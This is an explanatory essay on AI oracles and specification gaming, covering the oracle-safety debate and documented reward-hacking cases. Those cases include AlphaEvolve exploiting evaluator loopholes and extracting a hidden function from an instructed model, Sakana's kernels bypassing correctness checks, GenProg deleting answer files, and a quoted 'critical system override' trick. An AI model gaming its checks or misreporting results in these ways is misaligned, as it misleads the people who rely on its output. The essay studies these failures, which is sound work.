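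Bensinger anticipated this point, arguing that a system doesn't have to resemble a person to imitate people well, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. He expects that a system able to imitate humans at superhuman tasks would contain an alien kind of search. He also notes that truly new science lies outside the training data. This worry is fair for feats that no human has planned, but it is weaker for a malaria campaign, because a model that imitates what epidemiologists write will mostly propose nets and drugs, however strange its inner workings.

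Selecting for outcomes can undo the benefit of imitation. Suppose the developers have the same model write 100 plans and keep the one most likely to succeed. If harmful plans score higher because they take resources that nobody offered, the developers will keep a harmful plan whenever at least one of the 100 is harmful. If each plan independently has a 9% chance of being harmful, the probability that all 100 are harmless is less than one in ten thousand. Training on outcomes has a similar effect, since it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. But the harm returns only if harmful plans really do score higher, so the argument still depends on premise 2.

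Human approval might counter this, but commenters on Raemon's dialogue disagreed about how well. One optimist asked why it should matter whether good plans are 1% of the total or 0.00000001%. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, because each bit halves the number of candidates. The optimist proposed steering the search with a model trained to imitate a person's judgements.

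A critic replied that a person who needs ten hours to judge each plan would never get started. If one plan in ten billion is good, finding one would take about 11 million years on average. The critic said 100,000 years, apparently by treating the percentage as a fraction. The optimist answered that people don't have to wait for a good example. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, so the robot improved long before it succeeded. People could also mark which part of a plan they disliked.

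The optimist's method subtracts a penalty for disapproval. Let D(p) be the disapproval that plan p receives from its raters, and let the search maximize C(p) − c × D(p), where a larger c gives approval more weight. In the health office's case, suppose raters give the drainage plan a disapproval of 9, closing the clinics 6, the drug campaign 1 and the bed nets 0. With c = 1, draining the wetlands still wins, with 92 − 9 = 83. With c = 6, it scores 38 and the clinic plan 49, while the drug campaign wins with 54. But if the raters overlook what happens to untreated patients and give the clinic plan a disapproval of only 1, that plan scores 79 at c = 6 and wins. The penalty only counts against faults that raters notice, so the search favours plans whose faults they miss.

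The critic also objected that an AI may propose harmful plans for a structural reason rather than by bad luck. It is easy to tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but this doesn't make it easy to build one that never does. The optimist expected engineering to overcome such problems, and guessed that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Raemon's character had already wondered whether training an oracle to produce reasonable-seeming plans would help, or would just teach it to make bad plans seem reasonable.

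Premise 4 is therefore weak for models that mostly imitate people and stronger for models that developers have trained heavily on outcomes. Training changes which plans a model produces, so we can't work out the proportion of harmful ones from general facts about possible plans.

### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

In 2021, Shah summarized Yudkowsky's position as being that an oracle would be a small improvement at most, because "it is the plan itself that is risky". Yudkowsky objected that even this gave oracles too much credit. He wrote that leaving the execution to humans is no significant improvement if the plans are strong enough to save the world in human hands, and that an oracle whose plans are too weak to have large consequences is as useful as a rock.

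Shah disagreed, arguing that a plan carried out by people can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that they don't realize where it leads. An AI that acts by itself doesn't need a plan that complicated. Shah concluded that leaving execution to people raises the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly, perhaps by enough that AI could do important work before reaching that level.

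Yudkowsky's comparison with a rock makes more sense given that he wanted an AI for a "pivotal act", a deed big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Most people would ask an oracle for much less. A new antibiotic would be far more useful than a rock, and the plan for making it could still be short enough for chemists to follow. Shah's point seems right for requests of this size, provided the people involved usually notice when something is wrong.

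### When no fixed plan exists

The plans discussed so far have been complete documents. In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, doubted that an oracle could produce one for the hardest tasks, because the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write the whole plan in advance. A research programme of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. A surprising result may also force the researchers to rethink their basic concepts, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible surprise.

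Even chess is too unpredictable for a fixed list of moves. Other commenters discussed whether a perfect book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. One looked for an opening in which Black's replies were nearly forced. In a database of games, Black gave the expected reply 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% of the time over the first six moves. Multiplied together, these rates give only a 20% chance of still being on the planned path after six moves, and the commenter who had defended the idea gave it up.

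Soares concluded that an oracle facing such a task can do one of four things. It can report that it found no plan or run out of time and memory, both of which he considered useless. It can return a plan to build and run another reasoning system that responds to events as they happen, in which case that system has to be safe. Or it can ask people to keep sending it observations and tell them what to do one step at a time. The oracle itself then has to be safe, because it is steering events through the people who obey it.

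The fourth case resembles Tallinn's "master program", with people doing its job by hand. Its one advantage over a long fixed plan is that people can revise the question along the way. Another commenter observed that people's aims often change during a long task, so someone looking for a new job may want something different by the time they find one. A ten-year plan keeps the criterion from the day of the request, but an office that consults the oracle every month can ask something different when the first wells run dry. The office gains nothing, though, if it merely asks for the next step.

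Soares was less sure about smaller tasks. He thought that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, without any plan that needed a reasoning system to run it. He also accepted that rules of thumb can shorten a plan without adding a full reasoner. For example, a vaccination plan can include instructions for nurses to follow if a village refuses, without predicting which one will.

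If an oracle proposes building another AI, its users have to judge a design that may be harder to understand than any ordinary plan. Asking for a safe design doesn't solve this problem. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that an oracle that could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would already need a full understanding of what the right thing is. An oracle that scores plans by recorded malaria cases would design a system to keep recorded cases down. Once the health office switched it on, the system could close clinics and drain wetlands without anyone approving each step.

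## What have search programs reported when their criterion was wrong?

The health office's plans are invented, but real search programs have returned the same kind of answer for decades. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the criterion is a reward that an AI tries to increase. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write code, defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal "at the expense of the designer's intent". In the malaria example's notation, the search finds a candidate with a high C and a low V. Much of the research concerns agents that act on their own, but in several well-documented cases the program was closer to an oracle, because it only returned a circuit, a piece of software or a proof to people.

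### Circuits that depended on the room

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, like the one that keeps time in a digital watch. Engineers usually set its speed with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, but large capacitors are costly to build into microchips. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's search for an oscillator without capacitors. An evolutionary program proposed ways to connect ten transistors, keeping the best candidates from each round and varying them to make the next. A board of electronic switches turned each proposal into a real circuit, and the program scored the circuit's output.

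For a circuit with an average frequency f above 60 hertz (cycles per second), the criterion was:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings over two thousandths of a second. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target of 25,000 hertz, and the fraction is largest when the frequency stays constant. The term a rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so when he rewarded only oscillation in his first trials, the search had nothing to build on.

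Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well but were not stable oscillators. An oscilloscope, which displays a signal as it changes, showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The radio signal only had to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second that counted towards the score. If an engineer had built one of these circuits into a clock, the clock would have depended on the computers next to it.

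Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical circuit by up to 30%. The criterion measured only how each circuit performed on one laboratory bench.

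A few years earlier, Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had used a similar search to configure a chip to tell a 1,000 hertz signal from a 10,000 hertz one. Elektor Magazine's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that the search took thousands of generations to find a circuit that did this without a clock, and that parts of the circuit that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit's timing relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

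Thompson's circuit did what he asked and used less of the chip than a conventional design, so it was not a perverse instantiation. But an engineer who deleted the useless-looking parts from its diagram would have broken the circuit. Bostrom cites both experiments in *Superintelligence* as evidence that even simple searches return solutions people don't expect.

### Brakes and repairs that passed the test

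Joel Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). One comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 used an evolutionary program to design controllers for a system that catches landing aircraft with a cable. The criterion was low mechanical stress on the aircraft and pilot in a simulation. The search soon returned controllers with almost perfect scores, which was suspicious for such a hard problem. Feldt found that they applied forces too large for the simulation to store, so it recorded some as zero. In a real system, these controllers would probably have wrecked the aircraft and killed the pilot.

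Another search program, GenProg, repairs faulty software by varying it until it passes a set of tests. One test for a sorting program checked that the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg returned a version that always output an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. A user who installed this repair without reading it would have lost every list they tried to sort. In a different experiment, the test compared a program's output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted those files, and it and the other candidates then received full marks. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the top-scoring programs, which were still plainly broken.

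### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs an evolutionary search in which a language model writes and varies programs. The programs produce mathematical objects, and an evaluator supplied by the user scores them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematicians also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up of a problem.

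The first problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with a copy of itself, for every shift of the copy between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest of these overlaps divided by the square of the function's total area. Known functions scored 0.37, and earlier work had proved that no function can score above 0.411. The evaluator had to estimate the areas numerically, which computers usually do by sampling a function at many points. Such estimates can be wrong. For example, a function that equals 1 at every sampled point and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1 but a true area of 0. AlphaEvolve always ended up suggesting a very irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

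In another problem, the evaluator's geometry was wrong. The team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could find a known curve, which shows the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, the area under the curve y = √x between 0 and 1 is about 0.67, while the area under the line joining its ends is 0.5. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

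The team noticed the mistake when AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the smallest possible area. They replaced the straight lines with a boundary that can never pass below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer. They had told AlphaEvolve only to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what problem it was solving, so it couldn't take their intention into account.

AlphaEvolve did have the instruction when it was given a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to lay as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all perfect squares, which for n = 2025 takes 2,112 tiles. Its performance on other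 values of n was inconsistent, so the result met the evaluator's criterion but not the prompt's request. Someone who relied on the program for a 2,026 × 2,026 grid might have used more tiles than necessary.

Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, described another case in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post from November 2025. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they matched to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the distances indistinguishable at that precision. If the team had not looked more closely, it could have announced a false solution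 to a well-known open problem.

The published version of the experiment scales the polygon to a width of 1 and divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. A shortest side of 0.01 therefore multiplies the error by 10,000. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three equidistant neighbours, but none with four.

Such loopholes recur partly because a search needs partial credit. One of the team's problems was whether seven endless cylinders of the same width can all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would match the question exactly, but it wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless arrangement. The team instead measured how far each pair was from touching, which made the search faster and more successful. But nearly parallel cylinders might have scored well because of rounding errors, so the team required all the contacts to lie inside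 a fixed box. Layzell had made a similar trade-off when he rewarded noise to get his search started.

One experiment included what the team called an oracle. AlphaEvolve had to write a program to identify hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess and could spend 10 units to ask a simple question of a cheap language model that knew the function. The model had instructions never to reveal the function completely. Early programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. Later ones worded their questions so that the model sometimes gave the function away, for example by starting to discuss whether "1/(x+6)" was periodic.

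The team then allowed only the answers "yes" and "no". A reader of Tao's post pointed out that, in a related set of logic puzzles, a winning question included an announcement of a "critical system override" and an order to tell the truth. Nobody had asked for trickery in either experiment, but it scored well because the criterion rewarded whatever got a useful reply. The drainage plan's misleading description would score well for the same reason if an oracle's criterion included the health office's reaction.

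Better evaluators prevented some exploits. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. The team counted only the parts of a shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, so AlphaEvolve gained nothing from a sofa that passed through a wall between two recorded positions. It came within 0.02% of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. Tao wrote that designing an evaluator without loopholes takes a "non-trivial amount of human effort", and his team could do it because they learned what to fix from each exploit.

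### A hundredfold speed-up that wasn't

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites kernels, the small programs that graphics chips run when they train or use an AI model. The criterion was speed, provided that a kernel passed a test for correct results. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual ones, and it published these results before anyone found the loophole.

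People outside the company who tried the kernels got different results. One user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found that the code was subtly wrong, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana credited a reader with the handle main_horse with showing that the system had found a way to "cheat", according to a copy of its statement in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. These kernels reused memory that still held the correct results from an earlier calculation.

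A kernel that skips most of its calculation runs very fast. Suppose a laboratory had relied on a hundredfold speed-up for a calculation that normally took ten hours. It would have expected to wait six minutes, but with a threefold slowdown it would have waited 30 hours. Worse, the answer could have been wrong if the laboratory's memory held no earlier results for the kernel to reuse.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) notes that Sakana had tested the kernels in-house. Expert developers had therefore missed the fault before outsiders caught it. Those outsiders could run the code themselves. They would have had much less evidence if Sakana had published only the speeds.

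### Proofs of an easier statement

A search's criterion can be wrong even when a proof checker such as Lean verifies the results. Lean accepts only valid proofs, but as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, it checks a proof against the statement that somebody encoded, and can't establish that the statement means what people intended. If the encoded statement is easier than the intended one, a search will return a valid proof that doesn't answer the question.

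In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a forum of Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, later explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to help with the harder one, from the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a similar account, in which the system solved the "weaker version" within hours.

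Erdős himself had published the easier version in two little-known problem collections in 1997, so the error was not in the Lean translation. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. He also gave a reason to doubt this. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. If Erdős did miswrite the problem, the specification failure was in print for 28 years before a search reached it. Without Bloom's explanation, people might have believed that the harder question was settled and stopped working on it.

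Vague questions cause similar trouble. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how a user named Barreto obtained an AI proof of a problem whose wording on the website was unclear. The proof settled one version, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. Once forum members had agreed on the intended version, Barreto asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend the argument, and it did. Armstrong hoped for this kind of correction, in which a bad answer shows people how to improve the question. Joseph Myers, another member of the Lean forum, proposed doing this deliberately by running AI systems on a library of formal problems and reporting every faulty statement they exposed.

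Vetting the formal statement was practical for the Riemann hypothesis, a single famous conjecture, but it takes more work for thousands of less familiar problems, where few people know what the author intended.

### How often does it happen?

The individual cases don't show how common such failures are, but recent studies have begun to measure this. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up kernels and improve algorithms. It compares an easily computed score, which the agent tries to raise, with results on more realistic tasks that the researchers hold back. The held-back tasks stand in for V, so researchers can detect the fault from a gap between the two measures without reading the code.

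*EvilGenie* tests the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google). Codex and Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking, and all three agents showed misaligned behaviour. But the benchmark covers agents that act, so its results don't show how often an oracle would exploit a flawed criterion. The US standards agency NIST notes that agents often have flexible tools, such as code execution or internet access, and that each may open another loophole. An oracle that only returns text has fewer ways to interfere with its own test, though its answer can still exploit a flaw in the scoring.

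### Why people found these faults

These cases are strong evidence that a search will use routes its users did not think of, but they provide much less evidence about whether ambitious plans usually harm people. None of these programs needed to take anything that people depend on, and most of their users knew exactly what they wanted. Once Tao's team saw the bunched-up polygons, they could rule them out with a formula, but the health office would find it much harder to write down everything a wetland is worth.

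Many of the faults were also easy to notice. A score above 0.411 contradicted a theorem, and a hundredfold speed-up gave people a reason to try the code. But if AlphaEvolve had exploited the same integration error only slightly, for a false score of 0.39, the result would have looked like an ordinary new record. Published cases are ones that somebody caught, so we can't learn from them how many similar errors people have missed.

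In each of these cases, people could run or inspect the result with little effort. Layzell connected an oscilloscope, Feldt examined a simulation, and Sakana's critics ran the kernels on their own machines. Bloom only had to compare a short statement with an old paper. If the result was bad, they could throw it away and change the criterion. The health office can't test its plan for the whole district this way, because draining every wetland as a test is the same as carrying out the plan. It could drain one wetland first and watch the wells nearby, but some losses might appear only after most of the other wetlands had been drained.

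## When have people come to harm by acting on a machine's advice?

In most of those cases, somebody caught the fault before anyone relied on the result. But some people have come to harm by following other systems' advice. Asking what would have improved the advice helps explain why it was bad. Sometimes the system had wrong facts, and correcting them would have been enough. Sometimes it lacked context, such as what the person meant to do with the answer. But if the system scored its answers by the wrong criterion, more facts and context would not have helped. Only harm from a wrong criterion is a perverse instantiation in the strict sense.

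| Who came to harm | What people acted on | Cause | What would have improved the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients in the United States | A ranking by predicted cost | Wrong criterion | Ranking patients by illness |
| A man who gave up table salt | Bromide as a replacement for chloride | Missing context, probably | Knowing that he meant to eat it |
| A driver in North Carolina | A route over a collapsed bridge, according to a lawsuit | Wrong facts | An up-to-date map |

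### A risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools.

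The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, without any record of race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

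Health care costs generally rise with need, but they understate the need of patients who can't get to a clinic. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Because of this gap, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for White patients.

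In the notation of the malaria example, C was a patient's predicted cost and V was the patient's need for help. The algorithm predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Better predictions of cost would therefore have left the bias in place. Hospitals that trusted the software passed over some of the people they most wanted to help.

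This was a much milder perverse instantiation than draining every wetland. The programme was partly meant to save money, so predicting cost was not absurd, and many of the patients it selected were ill. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who qualified for help, but not how much sicker people became without it.

To estimate the size of the bias, they simulated a correction. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm in use has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted:

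| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a smaller gain than in the simulation. All three criteria sound sensible, and someone who compared them only by how well they predicted costs would have chosen total cost.

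Doctors could correct the ranking by enrolling patients who scored well below the automatic threshold. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor, who sees one patient at a time, would have found it hard to notice, because it appears in comparisons of thousands of patients with equal scores.

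Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a criterion that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were working on a better measure of health for a future version of the product.

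The repair required no new patient data and no new training method, because hospital records already contained a better measure of need.

### A salt substitute that was not for eating

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who told emergency department staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. His physical examination was normal, but a blood test seemed to show far too much chloride. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the doctors put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

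The chloride reading was false. The standard test can register bromide, a chemically similar substance, as chloride. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was common in the early twentieth century, when many non-prescription medicines contained bromide, but few doctors see it now.

Once he had improved, the man said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic drug. Two weeks after leaving, he was still well without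 the drug.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked, what answer he got or whether he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. They put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, and its reply also included bromide. The reply had a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

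This suggests that the cause was missing context. The case slightly resembles the malaria example, since bromide fits the words of the request but defeats its purpose. In that example, though, the oracle had the information that the health office would carry out its plan, and it still ranked the wetlands plan first. ChatGPT might have given a safe answer if the man had added that he planned to eat the substitute. If he did add that, ChatGPT's answer was simply wrong, and nobody can rule this out without the conversation.

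OpenAI responded in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none repeated the bromide mistake, though he found that their answers to health questions left things out. His test was informal, but the results fit the idea that newer chatbots supply more of the context users forget to mention.

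### A route over a missing bridge

On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from a party in Hickory, North Carolina. He had recently moved to the area and was using Google Maps. According to a lawsuit his family later filed, the app directed him over a bridge across Snow Creek that had partly collapsed in 2013. Nobody had repaired it, and there was no barricade, according to the legal information site Enjuris. His car fell about 20 feet, and he drowned.

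Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the family was suing Google for negligence. In September 2020, another resident had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to warn that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google emailed her two months later to confirm that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that the company did nothing more. Google expressed sympathy and told the Associated Press that it was reviewing the lawsuit. The family is also suing the road's private owners, according to its law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky (*Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners*, 2023).

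If the family's account is correct, the app's map was wrong. The app searched for a quick route, which is what a driver wants as long as the roads on the map exist. If the bridge had been removed from the map, the same search would have chosen another road and Paxson would probably have got home. This differs from the case of the hospital's algorithm, which already had the data it needed.

Another incident is harder to classify. On November 19, 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026 (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). The fault may have been in the facts, if the map listed the track as an ordinary road, or in the criterion, if the software had accurate information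 about the track but chose it because it ranked routes only by travel time. The route would have looked the same on the drivers' screens in either case.

### How often does chatbot advice lead to harm?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute that assigned 2,302 people to 20-minute conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow and that people would take it from almost anyone. But more than 60% also followed advice that the researchers' software had rated as high-stakes.

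A later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. A filter checked each message before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one such message. Participants with personal problems had no lasting gain in well-being over the control group.

People use some judgment when an AI advises them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Such judgment offers some protection against a careless answer, but less against a harmful plan with a good explanation.

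The largest study of real conversations is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation left someone with false beliefs or with value judgements that were not really their own, or led them to act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

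Since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, they mainly measured the potential for harm. They also counted conversations with moderate or severe potential in which a user's words suggested that the harm had happened. The rates of severe potential below are from Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
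|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The cases of distorted action most closely resemble following an oracle's plan. Users asked Claude what to write to a partner, a former partner or a relative, sent the message it drafted, and later returned to say they regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. The rate implies about 270 such conversations in the sample. It would mean 18,000 a day if there were 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate scale.

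The true number could be higher, because many people who regret a message never go back and tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't prove the advice was at fault, since people also regret messages they write themselves. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret, even when they had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

A wrong criterion may explain some of these cases, since developers often train chatbots partly on people's approval. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. When users seemed to have acted against their own values, ratings were below average. Training on users' first impressions would be a specification failure, with C as the user's immediate approval and V as the user's later opinion.

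But the researchers found only weak evidence that training has this effect. They took a preference model, software trained to score answers as people would, and had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude. Giving it more answers to choose from did little to change how often it chose a disempowering one. The preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it did better than one would expect from raw ratings.

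Surveys give much higher rates of harm. In one by the price-comparison service Uswitch, 23% of AI users reported that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That figure includes any problem a person could remember, and the most common was embarrassment. Uswitch also found that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without getting a second opinion.

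Counting only harms would make chatbot advice look worse than it is. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI's financial advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that are optimal under standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust after a change in income. Whether someone should trust a chatbot also depends on what they would do without it.

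### How would a local harm become a catastrophe?

None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. They support the last premise of the argument about harmful plans, that people will carry out a plan without noticing what is wrong with it. They don't show that ambitious plans usually harm people, because nobody asked these systems for anything ambitious.

One requirement for a catastrophe is a plan that affects more people for each person who follows it. The man who took bromide harmed only himself, but a health office that follows a single plan can affect everyone in a district, and a government can affect a whole country. A single user with enough power could therefore cause a catastrophe by following a harmful plan.

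Advice also has a greater effect when many people follow it. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed. It sent drivers onto a single-track country road, and people in three villages couldn't leave their homes, according to Loupia's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (2026). *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. A single car taking that road would not have caused them. Google has also deliberately used its influence over drivers, rerouting a small share of them in ten American cities to spread traffic more evenly, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

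Shared advice also makes it more likely that everyone is harmed at once. Suppose 1,000 towns each follow a different plan, and each plan has an independent 1% chance of ruining its town. About ten towns will be ruined, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is practically zero. If the towns all follow one plan that has a 1% chance of ruining every town, the expected loss is still ten towns, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is now 1%. There is a 99% chance that no town is ruined, so ordinary records of harm would usually show none and give little warning of the risk.

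The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more people it can harm. The man took bromide for three months before he reached hospital. If 1,000 people a day had started the same diet, 90,000 would have been taking bromide by the time the first fell as ill as he did. A shared source can also end the harm sooner, because one correction reaches everyone. A manufacturer can change the criterion of a risk score for all its customers, and Google can remove a bridge from every driver's map.

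A correction helps only people whom the plan has not already harmed permanently. The man with bromide poisoning recovered, and a hospital can enrol a patient next year whom it passed over this year. Paxson died, but a corrected map could still protect the next driver. A catastrophe would require permanent harm that reached a great many people before the first victims could warn the rest. The self-spreading organism that the health office might release against mosquitoes could cause such harm if it also wiped out insects that crops depend on.

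## Can the person who reads the plan spot the fault?

An oracle's plan can't ruin the health office's district until an official has read and agreed to it. Human review is the main reason to expect an oracle to be safe, and Karnofsky's argument for tools depends on it.

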